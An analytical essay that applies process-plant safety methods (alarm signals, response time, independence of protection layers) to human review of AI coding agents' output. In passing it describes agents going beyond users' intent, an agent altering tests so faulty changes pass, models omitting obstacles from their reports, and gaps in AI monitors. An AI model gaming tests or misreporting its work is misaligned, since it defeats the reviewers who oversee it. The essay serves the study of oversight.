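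Anthropic's figures for an earlier version of its classifier illustrate the difference. A fast first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage reduced this to 0.4%. Suppose the company in the running example had an equally accurate monitor that examined every code change that reaches the reviewers. The table compares this monitor with an ordinary hold point and with a rule that flags the 5% of changes in which the model states the least confidence.

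| What calls for the reviewer's attention | Sound changes per year | Defective changes per year | Share of signals that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every change, as at a hold point | 4,798 | 2.4 | 99.95% |
| Least confident 5% | at least 238 | at most 2.4 | at least 99% |
| Monitor, first stage only | 408 | 2.2 | 99.5% |
| Monitor, both stages | 19 | 2.0 | 91% |

**Separate monitor.** With both stages, each of the four reviewers gets about five flags a year, and roughly one in ten is real. Most are still false alarms, but there are few enough that a reviewer could treat every one as serious. The first response could also always be the same, which is to stop the change and then investigate. The flag should state the problem and its location, for example "this change removes the permission check on customer records". With only a risk score, the reviewer would have to repeat the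 whole inspection.

A failed test is a clear signal because it identifies something specific that does not work. Its false-alarm rate depends on how often the company's tests fail on sound code, which the company can estimate by investigating a sample of failures. In the example, the tests stop 21.6 serious defects a year. If 2% of sound changes failed by chance, there would also be about 96 false failures a year, so about four failures in five would be false. Staff would soon learn to rerun the tests instead of investigating the failures. The example already credits the tests, so the company could not credit them again as the reviewer's alarm.

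**The model's stated confidence.** A percentage beside every output becomes an alarm only when the company chooses a threshold, because the percentage alone does not mark anything as abnormal. The threshold largely determines the number of false alarms. With 2.4 defects a year, if a rule flags 5% of the changes, at least 99% of its flags must be false alarms, however accurate the model's confidence is. Flagging fewer changes reduces false alarms but misses more defects. The signal also comes from the system whose failure it is supposed to report, so this is the weakest of the three candidates.

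### Why silence does not mean safety

Every flag misses some defects, and the reviewer gets no signal when it does. In Anthropic's tests of the earlier classifier, the second stage removed most of the false alarms but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Most of the evidence comes from actions that somebody had noticed, either when an employee refused permission or when a later check flagged the session. Harmful actions that nobody noticed could not enter the sample, and a classifier may miss more of those.

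Miss rates were lower elsewhere, at 5.7% for artificial attempts to leak data and 11% for the dangerous commands in the later experiment with paid testers. This variation affects whether review can earn the tenfold credit. If people review only flagged items and the monitor misses 17% of defects, even a reviewer who never makes a mistake cannot earn that credit.

The obvious remedy is to have reviewers read the unflagged items as well. If they catch 95% of the flagged defects and half of the unflagged ones, and the monitor misses 17% of defects, about 0.3 of the 2.4 defects a year get through, or 13%. If they instead trust the monitor and approve every unflagged item, about 0.5 get through, or 21%. The monitor therefore improves the review most when reviewers keep reading every item as carefully as they would without it, which is hard to do when they seldom find a defect.

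The assumption that reviewers would catch half of what the monitor misses may be generous too. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers had rejected only 6 of those 116, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. The number is small, but it suggests that people do worse on the cases the classifier misses.

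People may be better than the classifier at judging whether the user agreed to a dangerous action. Anthropic examined the classifier's errors on real cases and found that the classifier had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user had asked an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent also overwrote the shared history of the code, which the user hadn't mentioned. The user knows what they meant, but they can catch the mistake only if they see the action, and the classifier's approval prevents that.

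Silence can also mean that nothing has examined the item. Claude Code's classifier doesn't examine file reads or edits within the project, partly because users can inspect those edits later. An edit that left out a permission check would therefore go unexamined, and a company that took the classifier's silence as approval would be accepting code the classifier had never seen.

A monitor that has stopped working raises no flags, so it looks the same as one with nothing to report. The Energy Institute lists the number of alarms that fail to sound when they should among the figures for plants to track on every shift. A company that relies on flags needs at least a record that the monitor examined each change, and a rule that holds back any change without that record.

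## Checking that there is enough time

In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, HSE expects plants to set alarm levels so that operators have time to carry out the defined response before things get worse. In LOPA, the team adds up the time each step of the response takes and compares the total with a limit.

### The test that plants apply

The process safety time runs from the deviation until nobody can prevent the harm any longer. The maximum allowable response time is the part of it within which the operator must have noticed the problem, decided what to do and done it. A response passes if

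detection time + decision time + action time ≤ maximum allowable response time

Bridges and colleagues usually want the maximum allowable response time to be at most half the process safety time. They also want it to exceed 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, or 10 minutes if someone has to go out into the plant. The limit has to be based on how the process behaves, not on how fast the team hopes the operator will be.

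**Detection.** EEMUA's *Operator Response Time* defines response time as starting when the alarm sounds. Bridges and colleagues start it earlier, when the process reaches the alarm's set point, so a slow sensor uses up some of the operator's time. Without an alarm, detection can take far longer than the rest of the response. If operators would notice the problem only on rounds they make every four hours, the team has to allow at least four hours for detection.

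People's estimates of how long the decision step takes vary so much that Bridges and colleagues fix the time in advance. They allow 5 minutes for a simple process that needs little or no diagnosis, and 10 minutes for a complex one where the operator has to work out the cause. For both figures, they assume an unambiguous cue, a control room that is always staffed, and a decision tool such as a troubleshooting guide.

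**Action.** At least two senior operators and a senior process engineer estimate how long the physical steps take, assuming that the diagnosis is right.

If the operator has less than 15 minutes for all three steps, expert judgement is not enough to support the usual PFD of 0.1, and the team needs drills or a more detailed calculation. The same applies if the response has no explicit criteria and instructions, involves several people, or gives the operator no sign of whether it has worked.

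The petrol tank from the earlier example illustrates the test, again with assumed numbers. During a delivery the level rises by 1 cm a minute. The alarm is 60 cm below the point of overflow, so the process safety time is 60 minutes and the maximum allowable response time is 30. The company then raises the alarm by 30 cm to store more petrol.

| Minutes | Alarm 60 cm below overflow | Alarm 30 cm below overflow |
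| --- | --- | --- |
| Process safety time | 60 | 30 |
| Maximum allowable response time | 30 | 15 |
| Detection | 2 | 2 |
| Decision | 10 | 10 |
| Action | 8 | 8 |
| Total response | 20 | 20 |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

In the second case, the operator would still close the valve ten minutes before the tank overflowed, at least on paper. The response fails because the rule keeps half the process safety time in reserve, for example for a wrong first guess or a stiff valve. Pumping twice as fast would have the same effect as moving the alarm. The team could also get the total down to exactly 15 minutes by calling the process simple and allowing 5 minutes for the decision, but they would need a good reason for that classification. A better remedy would be a valve that the operator can close from the control room, or an automatic trip.

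### Where the time allowances come from

These thresholds are conventions, and other practitioners use different ones. *Saved by the Bell* (2009), by the safety consultancy exida, requires more than 20 minutes for a PFD of 0.1. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, by Stack and Delanoy, describes a Dow Chemical method that also estimates decision and action times separately, then adjusts for working conditions.

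Bridges and colleagues base their 10 minutes on figures from Swain's nuclear handbook, which is also the source of the alarm-flood estimates. They report a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis if control-room staff have at least 10 minutes and 99% if they have 40, so another half hour cuts diagnosis failures by a factor of ten.

The evidence behind such figures is weak. In *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program*, Weston, Whitehead and Graves (1987) reviewed the handbook's curve for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and found that it came mainly from expert opinion, which the handbook itself calls speculative. They first tried to improve on it by asking operators and instructors at the LaSalle nuclear plant how hard various simulated events were to recognise and evaluate. The ratings were inconsistent and had little or no relation to how long the crews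 took. They then dropped the ratings and timed crews in simulated accidents, which gave them ten curves for different kinds of action.

For familiar alarms, the fixed allowances look generous. Bridges and colleagues report results from 98 drills of 12 alarm responses at three companies. Average times ranged from 2.2 to 7.0 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes, and every operator finished in time. However, the person running the drill handed the operator a card describing the alarm, so the drills didn't test whether the operator would have noticed the alarm.

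### The rule on novel faults

Bridges and colleagues give no decision time for a response that requires diagnosing a novel fault. They classify it as "Beyond LOPA", which means a team can't claim credit for it however much time the operator has.

The rule fits the rest of the method, because the 5 and 10 minutes assume a troubleshooting guide, and nobody can write one for a fault that no one has foreseen. Operators can't practise responding to such a fault either. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, notes that operators often have no time to look up a procedure, so they must practise the response until it is second nature.

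People can be very reliable on tasks they have prepared for. Gore, Dukelow and colleagues, in *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure*, found that nuclear operators failed only 45 of 4,071 critical tasks in simulator examinations, about 1.1%. They used these results to check a method for estimating errors made *after* a correct diagnosis, so the low failure rate doesn't show how reliable people are when they must first diagnose the problem.

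### A hold point turns the deadline into a workload

A defective code change does no harm while it waits at a hold point, so its process safety time is as long as the company is willing to leave it in the queue. Each change therefore passes the plant's test almost automatically. However, reviewers do face a deadline if the system releases a change when nobody has responded within an hour, or if the change is an urgent security fix, because delaying the fix is itself harmful.

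Usually, though, the scarce resource is the reviewers' time. Suppose the four reviewers in the running example have 440 hours a year between them for review, or about two hours a week each. For 4,800 changes, that gives

440 × 60 ÷ 4,800 = 5.5 minutes per change

The reviewer has 5.5 minutes to understand the change, look for a defect that is probably not there, decide, and record the decision. An operator in a complex plant gets 10 minutes for the decision alone, and an alarm has already signaled a problem. The comparison is loose, since some code changes are only a few lines long. But 5.5 minutes is short enough that a company should want direct evidence that its reviewers can do the job in that time.

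The assumed 440 hours is low by industry standards. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) puts the share of developers' time spent on code review at 10–15%. For four people who each work 1,760 hours a year, that would be 704 to 1,056 hours, or about 9 to 13 minutes per change. The same paper cites an average of about 60 minutes at Google for actively shepherding a change from submission to integration. That covers more than reading the code, so it isn't a target for reviewers, but an hour per change would take 4,800 hours a year, nearly eleven times the assumed 440.

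A company can also do the calculation in reverse to find how many changes its reviewers have time to read. If a careful review takes 15 minutes on average, 440 hours is enough for 1,760 changes, and the other 3,040 are left waiting. People will probably want those released too. If reviewers approve them without reading them, and serious defects are equally common in both groups, 63% of those defects get through even if reviewers catch every one in the changes they read.

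Spending the time unevenly may help. The reviewers could give 15 minutes to each of the 1,000 riskiest changes, which takes 250 hours, and use the remaining 190 hours to give the other 3,800 changes 3 minutes each. This helps only if the company can tell in advance which changes are likely to have serious defects.

The time per change can also shrink without anyone deciding to reduce it. If the agent starts writing 9,600 changes a year and the reviewers' hours stay the same, each change gets 2.75 minutes. A company that claims credit for a hold point should write down the number of changes and reviewer-hours it assumed, and redo the analysis when either number differs much from what it assumed.

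### Supervising an agent while it works

Under live supervision the agent doesn't wait for its supervisor, so the plant's test applies unchanged. Suppose an agent issues a command every ten seconds, and its supervisor needs a minute to notice an odd command, understand it and press stop. By then the agent has issued about six more. How much this matters depends on whether the company can undo what the agent did.

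| What the agent does | When it is too late to prevent harm |
| --- | --- |
| Sends customer records to an outside address | At once |
| Deletes a database that has no backup | When the command finishes |
| Merges a faulty change at 5 p.m. that goes live at 9 a.m. | After 16 hours |
| Deletes a file that the system keeps for 30 days | After 30 days |

With a minimum response time of 5 minutes and half of the process safety time held in reserve, the process safety time has to be more than 10 minutes. Review therefore can't be credited in the first two cases, even if the supervisor is very alert. The other two cases leave plenty of time, but only if someone discovers the problem soon enough. For the faulty merge, the maximum allowable response time is 8 hours, so a supervisor who reads the agent's log once a day, at noon, would find it too late. A supervisor who reads it every evening at 8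 p.m. would have 5 hours left to decide and act.

Companies will therefore usually gain more from making an agent's actions reversible than from asking supervisors to react faster. Backups, delayed deletion and gradual releases lengthen the process safety time. Many developers seem to want something similar. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents what would make them grant more autonomy. More than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

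A company can also give reviewers time by making the agent wait for permission before each action, but this adds to their workload, and Anthropic's experiment showed that people may reject few dangerous requests. Among the developers in the survey who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Wu and colleagues point out that an action such as reading a file of secrets may leave no trace in the finished code, in which case a reviewer would not find it however long they spent on the code.

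### How long reviewers really take

Some formal reviews have been too short for the reviewer to read anything. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnoses that Cigna would accept for it, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the account. It said that the system sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures, that the reviews came after treatment and so did not deny anyone care, and that the software only matched codes and was not AI. These objections do not change the calculated review time, but they do affect how much harm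 a wrong rejection could do.

For AI-written code, most of the available data are about elapsed time, which includes the hours a change spends waiting in a queue. They don't agree with each other very well:

- *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found similar review times for agent-written and human-written changes.
- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agent-written changes faster in every quarter, but with a negligible effect size overall.
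- Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that projects merged agent-written changes several times faster than human ones, with less discussion.
- Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, reports figures from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As teams went from low to high use of AI, the median duration of a review rose by 441.5%.

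The studies probably disagree partly because the first three compare changes by author, whereas Faros AI compares teams by how much AI they use. If a team's queue gets longer, every change in it takes longer, whoever wrote it.

A longer wait doesn't mean a more careful review, either. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written changes in open-source projects. Between the earlier and later halves of their reviews, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, and the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to their latest tenth. Yu and colleagues think the changes got less active inspection despite the longer wait. They didn't directly measure the code's quality, so the agents may have improved, leaving less to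 comment on.

Some evidence suggests that AI-written code needs more work from reviewers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on it than on human-written code. This increase is small compared with the extra review work created when an agent doubles the number of changes.

The time a change takes to merge is an upper limit on how long any review before the merge took. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers 230 agent-written changes that projects merged in May and June 2026. The median time to merge was 4.3 hours for the agent Cursor but 11 minutes for OpenAI's Codex. So for half of the Codex changes, any reviewer had at most 11 minutes before the merge, including the time before they opened the change.

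The more serious problem is changes that get no review time. In Amplifying's sample, 44.3% of changes had no human reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written changes and found that 61% had no recorded review and only about 16% showed any human participation. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written code. Faros AI, however, found that merges without any review rose by 31.3% as teams used more AI.

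A missing record doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the code, since developers may read it on their own screens before they submit it. But a protection layer has to be auditable, so a company can't count reviews that left no record. Even 14% of changes going unreviewed is too many for the usual credit, a PFD of 0.1, which allows the layer to miss 10% of serious defects in total. If serious defects are as common in the unreviewed changes as in the rest, 14% of them get through even if reviewers make no mistakes. Projects that skip only trivial changes would do better, but they would need to show that those changes are trivial.

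### Is an unfamiliar AI error a novel fault?

If the rule on novel faults applies to AI review, giving reviewers more time per change would not be enough for the review to be credited. Bridges and colleagues wrote the rule for plants, and there are reasonable arguments for and against applying it to AI review.

The argument for applying it is that each change is different, so a reviewer usually has no list of possible defects to work from and has to imagine how the change could go wrong. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners what evidence was sufficient for them to approve a change. For AI-written changes, they relied less on test coverage, and 55.2% chose their own reasoning through critical cases, compared with 28.5% for human-written changes. Reasoning through cases in this way looks a lot like diagnosis without a troubleshooting guide.

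The counterargument is that the reviewer doesn't need a diagnosis. An operator who stops a delivery when the high-level alarm sounds doesn't have to know whether the planner or the gauge was at fault. Similarly, a reviewer can reject a change merely because nobody has shown that it is safe, and leave someone else to find out what is wrong. The response is then the same for every defect, including those nobody has seen before.

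The second argument depends on reviewers reliably rejecting whatever they cannot explain. In the survey, only 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change they were still unsure about, though that is well above the 19.4% for human-written changes. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code. They accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, so difficulty seems to have made them more lenient. Without an alarm, a reviewer may also never become unsure about a plausible-looking change.

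A company should probably apply the rule separately to each kind of defect. For a familiar defect, such as a missing permission check, it can give reviewers an explicit question, such as whether every route to customer records checks the user's permission. Reviewers can practise answering that question, and the company can time them. A reviewer may still notice defects that no such question covers, but the company should claim no credit for that.

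The share of serious defects that the company's questions cover limits the total credit. Suppose the questions cover 80% of the serious defects that reach its reviewers, and the reviewers catch 95% of those. The 5% they miss is 4% of all serious defects, and the company has to assume that they also miss the 20% that the questions don't cover. The resulting PFD is 0.24, roughly a fourfold reduction in risk. For a tenfold credit, the questions would have to cover at least 90% of serious defects, even if the reviewers answered every question correctly.

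## Checking that the reviewer is independent of the cause

A reviewer with a clear signal and plenty of time can still miss a defect if whatever caused it also misleads the reviewer. Plants guard against this by requiring protection layers to be independent. *LOPA in Action* (Bridges and Casarez, 2020) applies this rule to the cause as well as to the other layers. The same person may therefore qualify as an independent layer in some scenarios but not others.

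### What plants refuse to credit

An operator whose own error started the event gets no credit for correcting it. In the petrol tank example, this rules out the planner who overestimated the room in the tank. Bridges and colleagues justify the exclusion by listing possible causes of such an error, including fatigue, illness, distraction, overload, faulty instructions and lack of knowledge. Most of these causes last longer than the error. For example, a planner who took the tank's capacity from an outdated table will probably use the same table to check the result.

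An alarm gets no credit if it depends on the sensor or controller whose failure started the event, because a broken sensor can't warn of its own failure. Bridges and Casarez apply the same reasoning to shared supplies. If the event begins with a power failure, a safeguard that needs that power gets no credit.

A response also gets no credit if it works through another layer's valve. Suppose the operator at the petrol tank answers the alarm by closing the automatic trip's valve. The valve sticks on 0.6% of demands, the rest of the trip fails on 0.4%, and the rest of the operator's response fails on 9.4%. Each layer then has about the same PFD as before, 1% for the trip and 10% for the operator, and multiplying them gives a combined PFD of 0.1%. But a stuck valve defeats both layers, so the true figure is about 0.64%. The operator reduces the risk by a factor of 1.6 instead of ten.

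Bridges and colleagues give the example of a plant that feeds its pumps from storage spheres, where an operator has to switch to another sphere when the level gets low. The initiating event is that the operator fails to switch in time. The ordinary level display and its low-level alarm are part of that cause and get no credit, because the operator was already supposed to be acting on that reading. A second alarm, from separate transmitters in the safety system, may count, since it leaves more than 60 minutes to switch. The example doesn't specify who answers the second alarm, but under the rule about operators, it should be someone other than the person who failed to switch.

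Teams also have to be careful about crediting checks that are part of normal work. The basic process control system runs the plant in normal operation, and Chambers cites a definition of it that includes the operators' actions as well as the equipment. If an operator's routine check of the tank level normally helps keep the tank from overfilling, a failure of that check is part of the initiating event, so the team can't also count the check as a protection layer. The usage rules from Purdue University allow credit for the operator only once.

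### Buncefield and the stuck gauge

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. Early the next morning, the tank's level gauge stuck. The operators' screen showed a constant level while the tank kept filling at more than 500 cubic metres an hour. The high-level alarm relied on the same gauge, so it stayed silent too, as *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* describes.

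The tank had a separate high-level switch with its own sensor, which should have sounded another alarm and shut off the flow but did neither. The switch had a test lever that only a padlock held in the right position. Many users thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and nobody put it back after installing this switch in 2004. Without the padlock, the lever dropped and the switch could no longer respond to a high level. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people and causing losses of about £1 billion.

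On paper, the tank had three safeguards: the gauge's alarm, the switch's alarm and the switch's automatic shut-off. A team that gave each a tenfold credit would have claimed a thousandfold reduction in risk. But when the cause is a stuck gauge, the gauge's alarm gets no credit. The switch's alarm and shut-off shared a sensor, so they count as one layer. That leaves a single tenfold credit, which depended on a switch that wasn't working.

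The switch was independent of the gauge in the sense that LOPA requires, since it failed for its own reason. But poor management of maintenance lay behind both failures. The gauge had stuck at least 14 times in about three months, and the depot had no effective way to log the fault or bring it to senior staff. No one properly checked how the new switch differed from the one it replaced. Poor management of this kind can degrade every device on a site, and a team that compares only sensors and valves will not notice it.

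Plants still make the simpler mistake too. HSE's safety bulletin *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (December 2023) describes an incident in a unit that captures petrol vapour at a fuel terminal. The control system failed and left the inlet and outlet valves open. The overfill protection relied on the same control system, so it failed as well, and petrol poured out of the unit's air stack. The overheating protection and emergency shutdown also relied on that system.

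HSE told owners of such units to examine the control system itself and compare it with the drawings and earlier risk analyses. The bulletin also quotes the IEC 61511 clause on devices shared by the control system and the safety system. A device may not be shared if its failure could both create the need for a safety function and disable that function, unless an analysis has confirmed that the overall risk is acceptable.

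### Four links between an AI failure and its reviewer

Human review of AI output can fail the independence test in at least four ways. Three have close counterparts in a plant.

| Link | Nearest counterpart in a plant |
| --- | --- |
| The reviewer wrote the faulty request | The operator whose own error started the event |
| The reviewer sees only the AI's summary, tests or explanation | An alarm fed by the failed gauge |
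| The reviewer checks the output with the same or a similar model | A second gauge with the same design fault |
| The AI's answer sways the reviewer's judgement | None among the standard exclusions |

**The faulty request.** Suppose a developer at the company in the running example asks the agent to let "staff" see customer records, believing that company policy allows this. The policy actually allows only support staff to see them. The agent does what the developer asked. When the same developer reviews the change, it looks correct because it matches their mistaken belief.

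The draft *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) uses a tax return to show why such errors persist. Somebody who waits a day before redoing the arithmetic will have forgotten the first calculation, so the second attempt is essentially independent. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, the person will probably misread it the same way again. By the same logic, a developer who puts a change aside overnight may spot a typing error but not a misunderstanding of the policy.

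Whaley and Kelly (2012) draw a similar distinction in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, which covers a simplified method for estimating human error in nuclear plants. They consider another error more likely after a mistake, in which the operator misunderstands the situation, unless new information corrects the misunderstanding. They don't consider one more likely after a slip, in which the operator understands the situation but does the wrong thing. LOPA's exclusion is stricter because it covers both kinds of error, which is sensible when a team can't tell in advance which will occur.

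The exclusion applies only to defects that come from the request. If the agent departs from a sound request, the requester is independent of the cause and may be the best person to notice. Suppose requesters review their own agents' changes, and faulty requests cause a quarter of the 2.4 serious defects that reach review each year. If the reviewers miss all 0.6 of those and 10% of the other 1.8, about 0.78 defects a year get through. The overall miss rate is then nearly a third, compared with 10% for defects that the reviewers did not cause.

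A reviewer who reads only what the AI agent writes about its work is in the same position as the Buncefield operators. Swain and Guttmann give a similar example of a tax firm whose customer brings in false but believable records. The firm's accountants can't discover the error, however good they are, because all their work rests on those records.

Being careful does not help much if the evidence looks normal. McLeod (2016), in *Issues In Assuring Human Controls in Layers-of-Defences Strategies*, describes a crew that was pumping nitrogen into a pipeline they thought was open. A valve was closed, and the pressure drove the needle of a small gauge right round to zero. The crew concluded that no nitrogen was flowing and asked for more, and within two minutes the equipment gave way. McLeod points out that the company would have expected them to stop if in doubt, but they had no doubt.

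An agent's account can mislead by leaving something out. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI has added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce such omissions. An upgrade can therefore make the initiating event less frequent while making the reviewer's evidence worse.

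In the running example, the missing file might be the list of people allowed to read customer records. If the agent guesses who belongs on the list and writes only that it has "added permission checks", a reviewer who relies on this summary has no reason to object. If the agent's summaries reveal 70% of serious defects, a reviewer who reads only the summaries will miss at least 30%.

Test results can fail in the same way. In the earlier variation of the example, the agent alters the tests once a year to let a faulty change through, so 3.3 defects a year reach the reviewers. If the reviewers miss 10% of all defects, 0.33 a year get through. But if they approve the faulty change because the tests passed, they miss that defect and 10% of the other 2.3, so 1.23 a year get through. The company has then counted the tests and the reviewers as two layers, although the agent can defeat both by altering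 the tests.

A reviewer who finds a change hard to follow may ask an AI system whether it is safe. If that system is the model that wrote the change, or a similar one, the second answer may repeat the first error. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a person checking the sum of a column of figures. They assign high dependence if the person adds in the same direction again, and low dependence if the person adds from the bottom up the second time. But if a badly written 3 looks like an 8, the person may well misread it both times, even after changing direction. Likewise, a false comment in the code, such as "permissions checked elsewhere", could mislead two quite different models.

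Choosing another developer's model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies with different designs. The models in that study are now old and the tasks were not code review, so the 60% figure can't be used in a calculation. The findings are still a good reason not to multiply two models' miss rates as if their errors were independent.

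**The AI's influence on judgement.** The reviewer may also have all the evidence needed to see that the AI's answer is wrong and still accept it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The standard exclusions don't mention it, probably because a gauge gives a reading rather than an argued conclusion. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) suggests how it could affect engineers who review an AI's safety analysis. They may look only for the kinds of hazard the AI listed, spend most of their time checking those, and doubt themselves when they find a hazard the AI left out. Siddique assumes that 60–70% of the effort goes into checking the AI's findings, but did not measure this.

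### Experiments with wrong AI advice

Researchers can measure this influence by deliberately giving experts wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

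| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Every reading in the study came with a suggestion, so the study doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. Also, a wrong rating is not always a missed cancer, because the scale has several steps.

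In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided baseline, and the difference between biased predictions with and without highlighting was not statistically significant. So the explanations did not reliably help clinicians recognise a bad prediction, which is the help a company hopes for when it has an AI system explain its output to a reviewer.

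Later experiments used chatbots, whose answers are more like those reviewers see now. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a course on using AI, to two groups. Each doctor was given six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

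The effect can be smaller. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The experts abandoned initially correct estimates after wrong advice at a rate of 7%, but their overall performance improved. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, although it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

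Outside medicine, Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

None of these experts was reviewing code, and today's models are wrong less often than those in the experiments. Better models give reviewers wrong advice less often, but they don't necessarily make reviewers better at rejecting it. They may make wrong advice harder to reject, because users have good reason to trust a system that is nearly always right.

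The experiments agree that experts make more errors when they see a wrong answer, but the size of the increase varies a great deal. A company therefore shouldn't assume that the miss rate of reviewers who work without AI advice also holds for reviewers who see the AI's conclusion first.

### From a yes-or-no rule to degrees of dependence

LOPA has no entry for a reviewer who is partly independent. Bridges and Casarez require a protection layer to reduce the risk at least tenfold, so a safeguard either qualifies for that credit or gets none. Nuclear engineers use a graded scale instead. The handbook by Swain and Guttmann has five levels of dependence between one human action and the next, which Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine into a single formula. With the weight written as a fraction, it is

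P(second fails, given that the first has failed) = a + (1 − a) × k

Here k is the probability that the second action would fail if it were independent, and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. In a fraction a of cases the second action fails because the first did, and in the rest it fails with probability k.

Engineers developed the formula for successive human actions, so applying it to an AI system's error and a human reviewer is an analogy. Suppose the reviewers in the running example would miss 10% of serious defects if they were independent of the cause.

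| Level of dependence | a | Miss rate | Risk reduction | Defects that get through per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | 0.1 | 10 times | 0.24 |
| Low | 1/20 | 0.145 | 6.9 times | 0.35 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.23 | 4.4 times | 0.55 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.55 | 1.8 times | 1.32 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | None | 2.4 |

The miss rate cannot fall below a, however skilled the reviewer is. At moderate dependence, a reviewer who would otherwise catch everything still misses one defect in seven, so the review cannot qualify for a tenfold credit. At low dependence, the reviewer's independent miss rate would have to be about 5% instead of 10% to qualify. Beyond a certain point, a company gains more from removing links between the AI and the reviewer than from finding better reviewers.

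The table also makes LOPA's strict rule look more reasonable. With high dependence, the reviewer reduces the risk less than twofold, which is close to nothing in a method that rounds to powers of ten. The rule is harsher on low dependence, where the reviewer still reduces the risk almost sevenfold.

The experiments give a rough idea of which levels are realistic. If diagnostic accuracy in the study by Jabbour and colleagues fell from 73.0% to 61.7% with biased advice, a is about 0.15, or close to moderate. The mammography study gives 0.45 for the very experienced radiologists and 0.75 for the inexperienced ones, if their error rate with correct suggestions is used in place of their unaided error rate. Correct suggestions probably helped them, so their unaided error rate was probably higher, which would make these values of a too high. Even so, the results make it hard to defend assuming zero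 dependence for a reviewer who sees the AI's conclusion first.

The levels have little evidence behind them. Yang and Park point out that the handbook gives no documented basis for the values 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 and recommends revising them as data become available. Yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park made a start on this with data from student operators on a simplified nuclear simulator. In one pair of actions, the first failed in 33% of trials and both failed in 7%, so the second failed in about a fifth of the cases where the first had. Across eight pairs, their estimates of a ranged from about 20% to 100%.

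These estimates are preliminary, and each rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. All eight pairs had at least one such trial. A pair with none would have scored zero, so the range may be too high. Still, the range suggests that analysts should not choose "low" merely because it is the most convenient level above zero.

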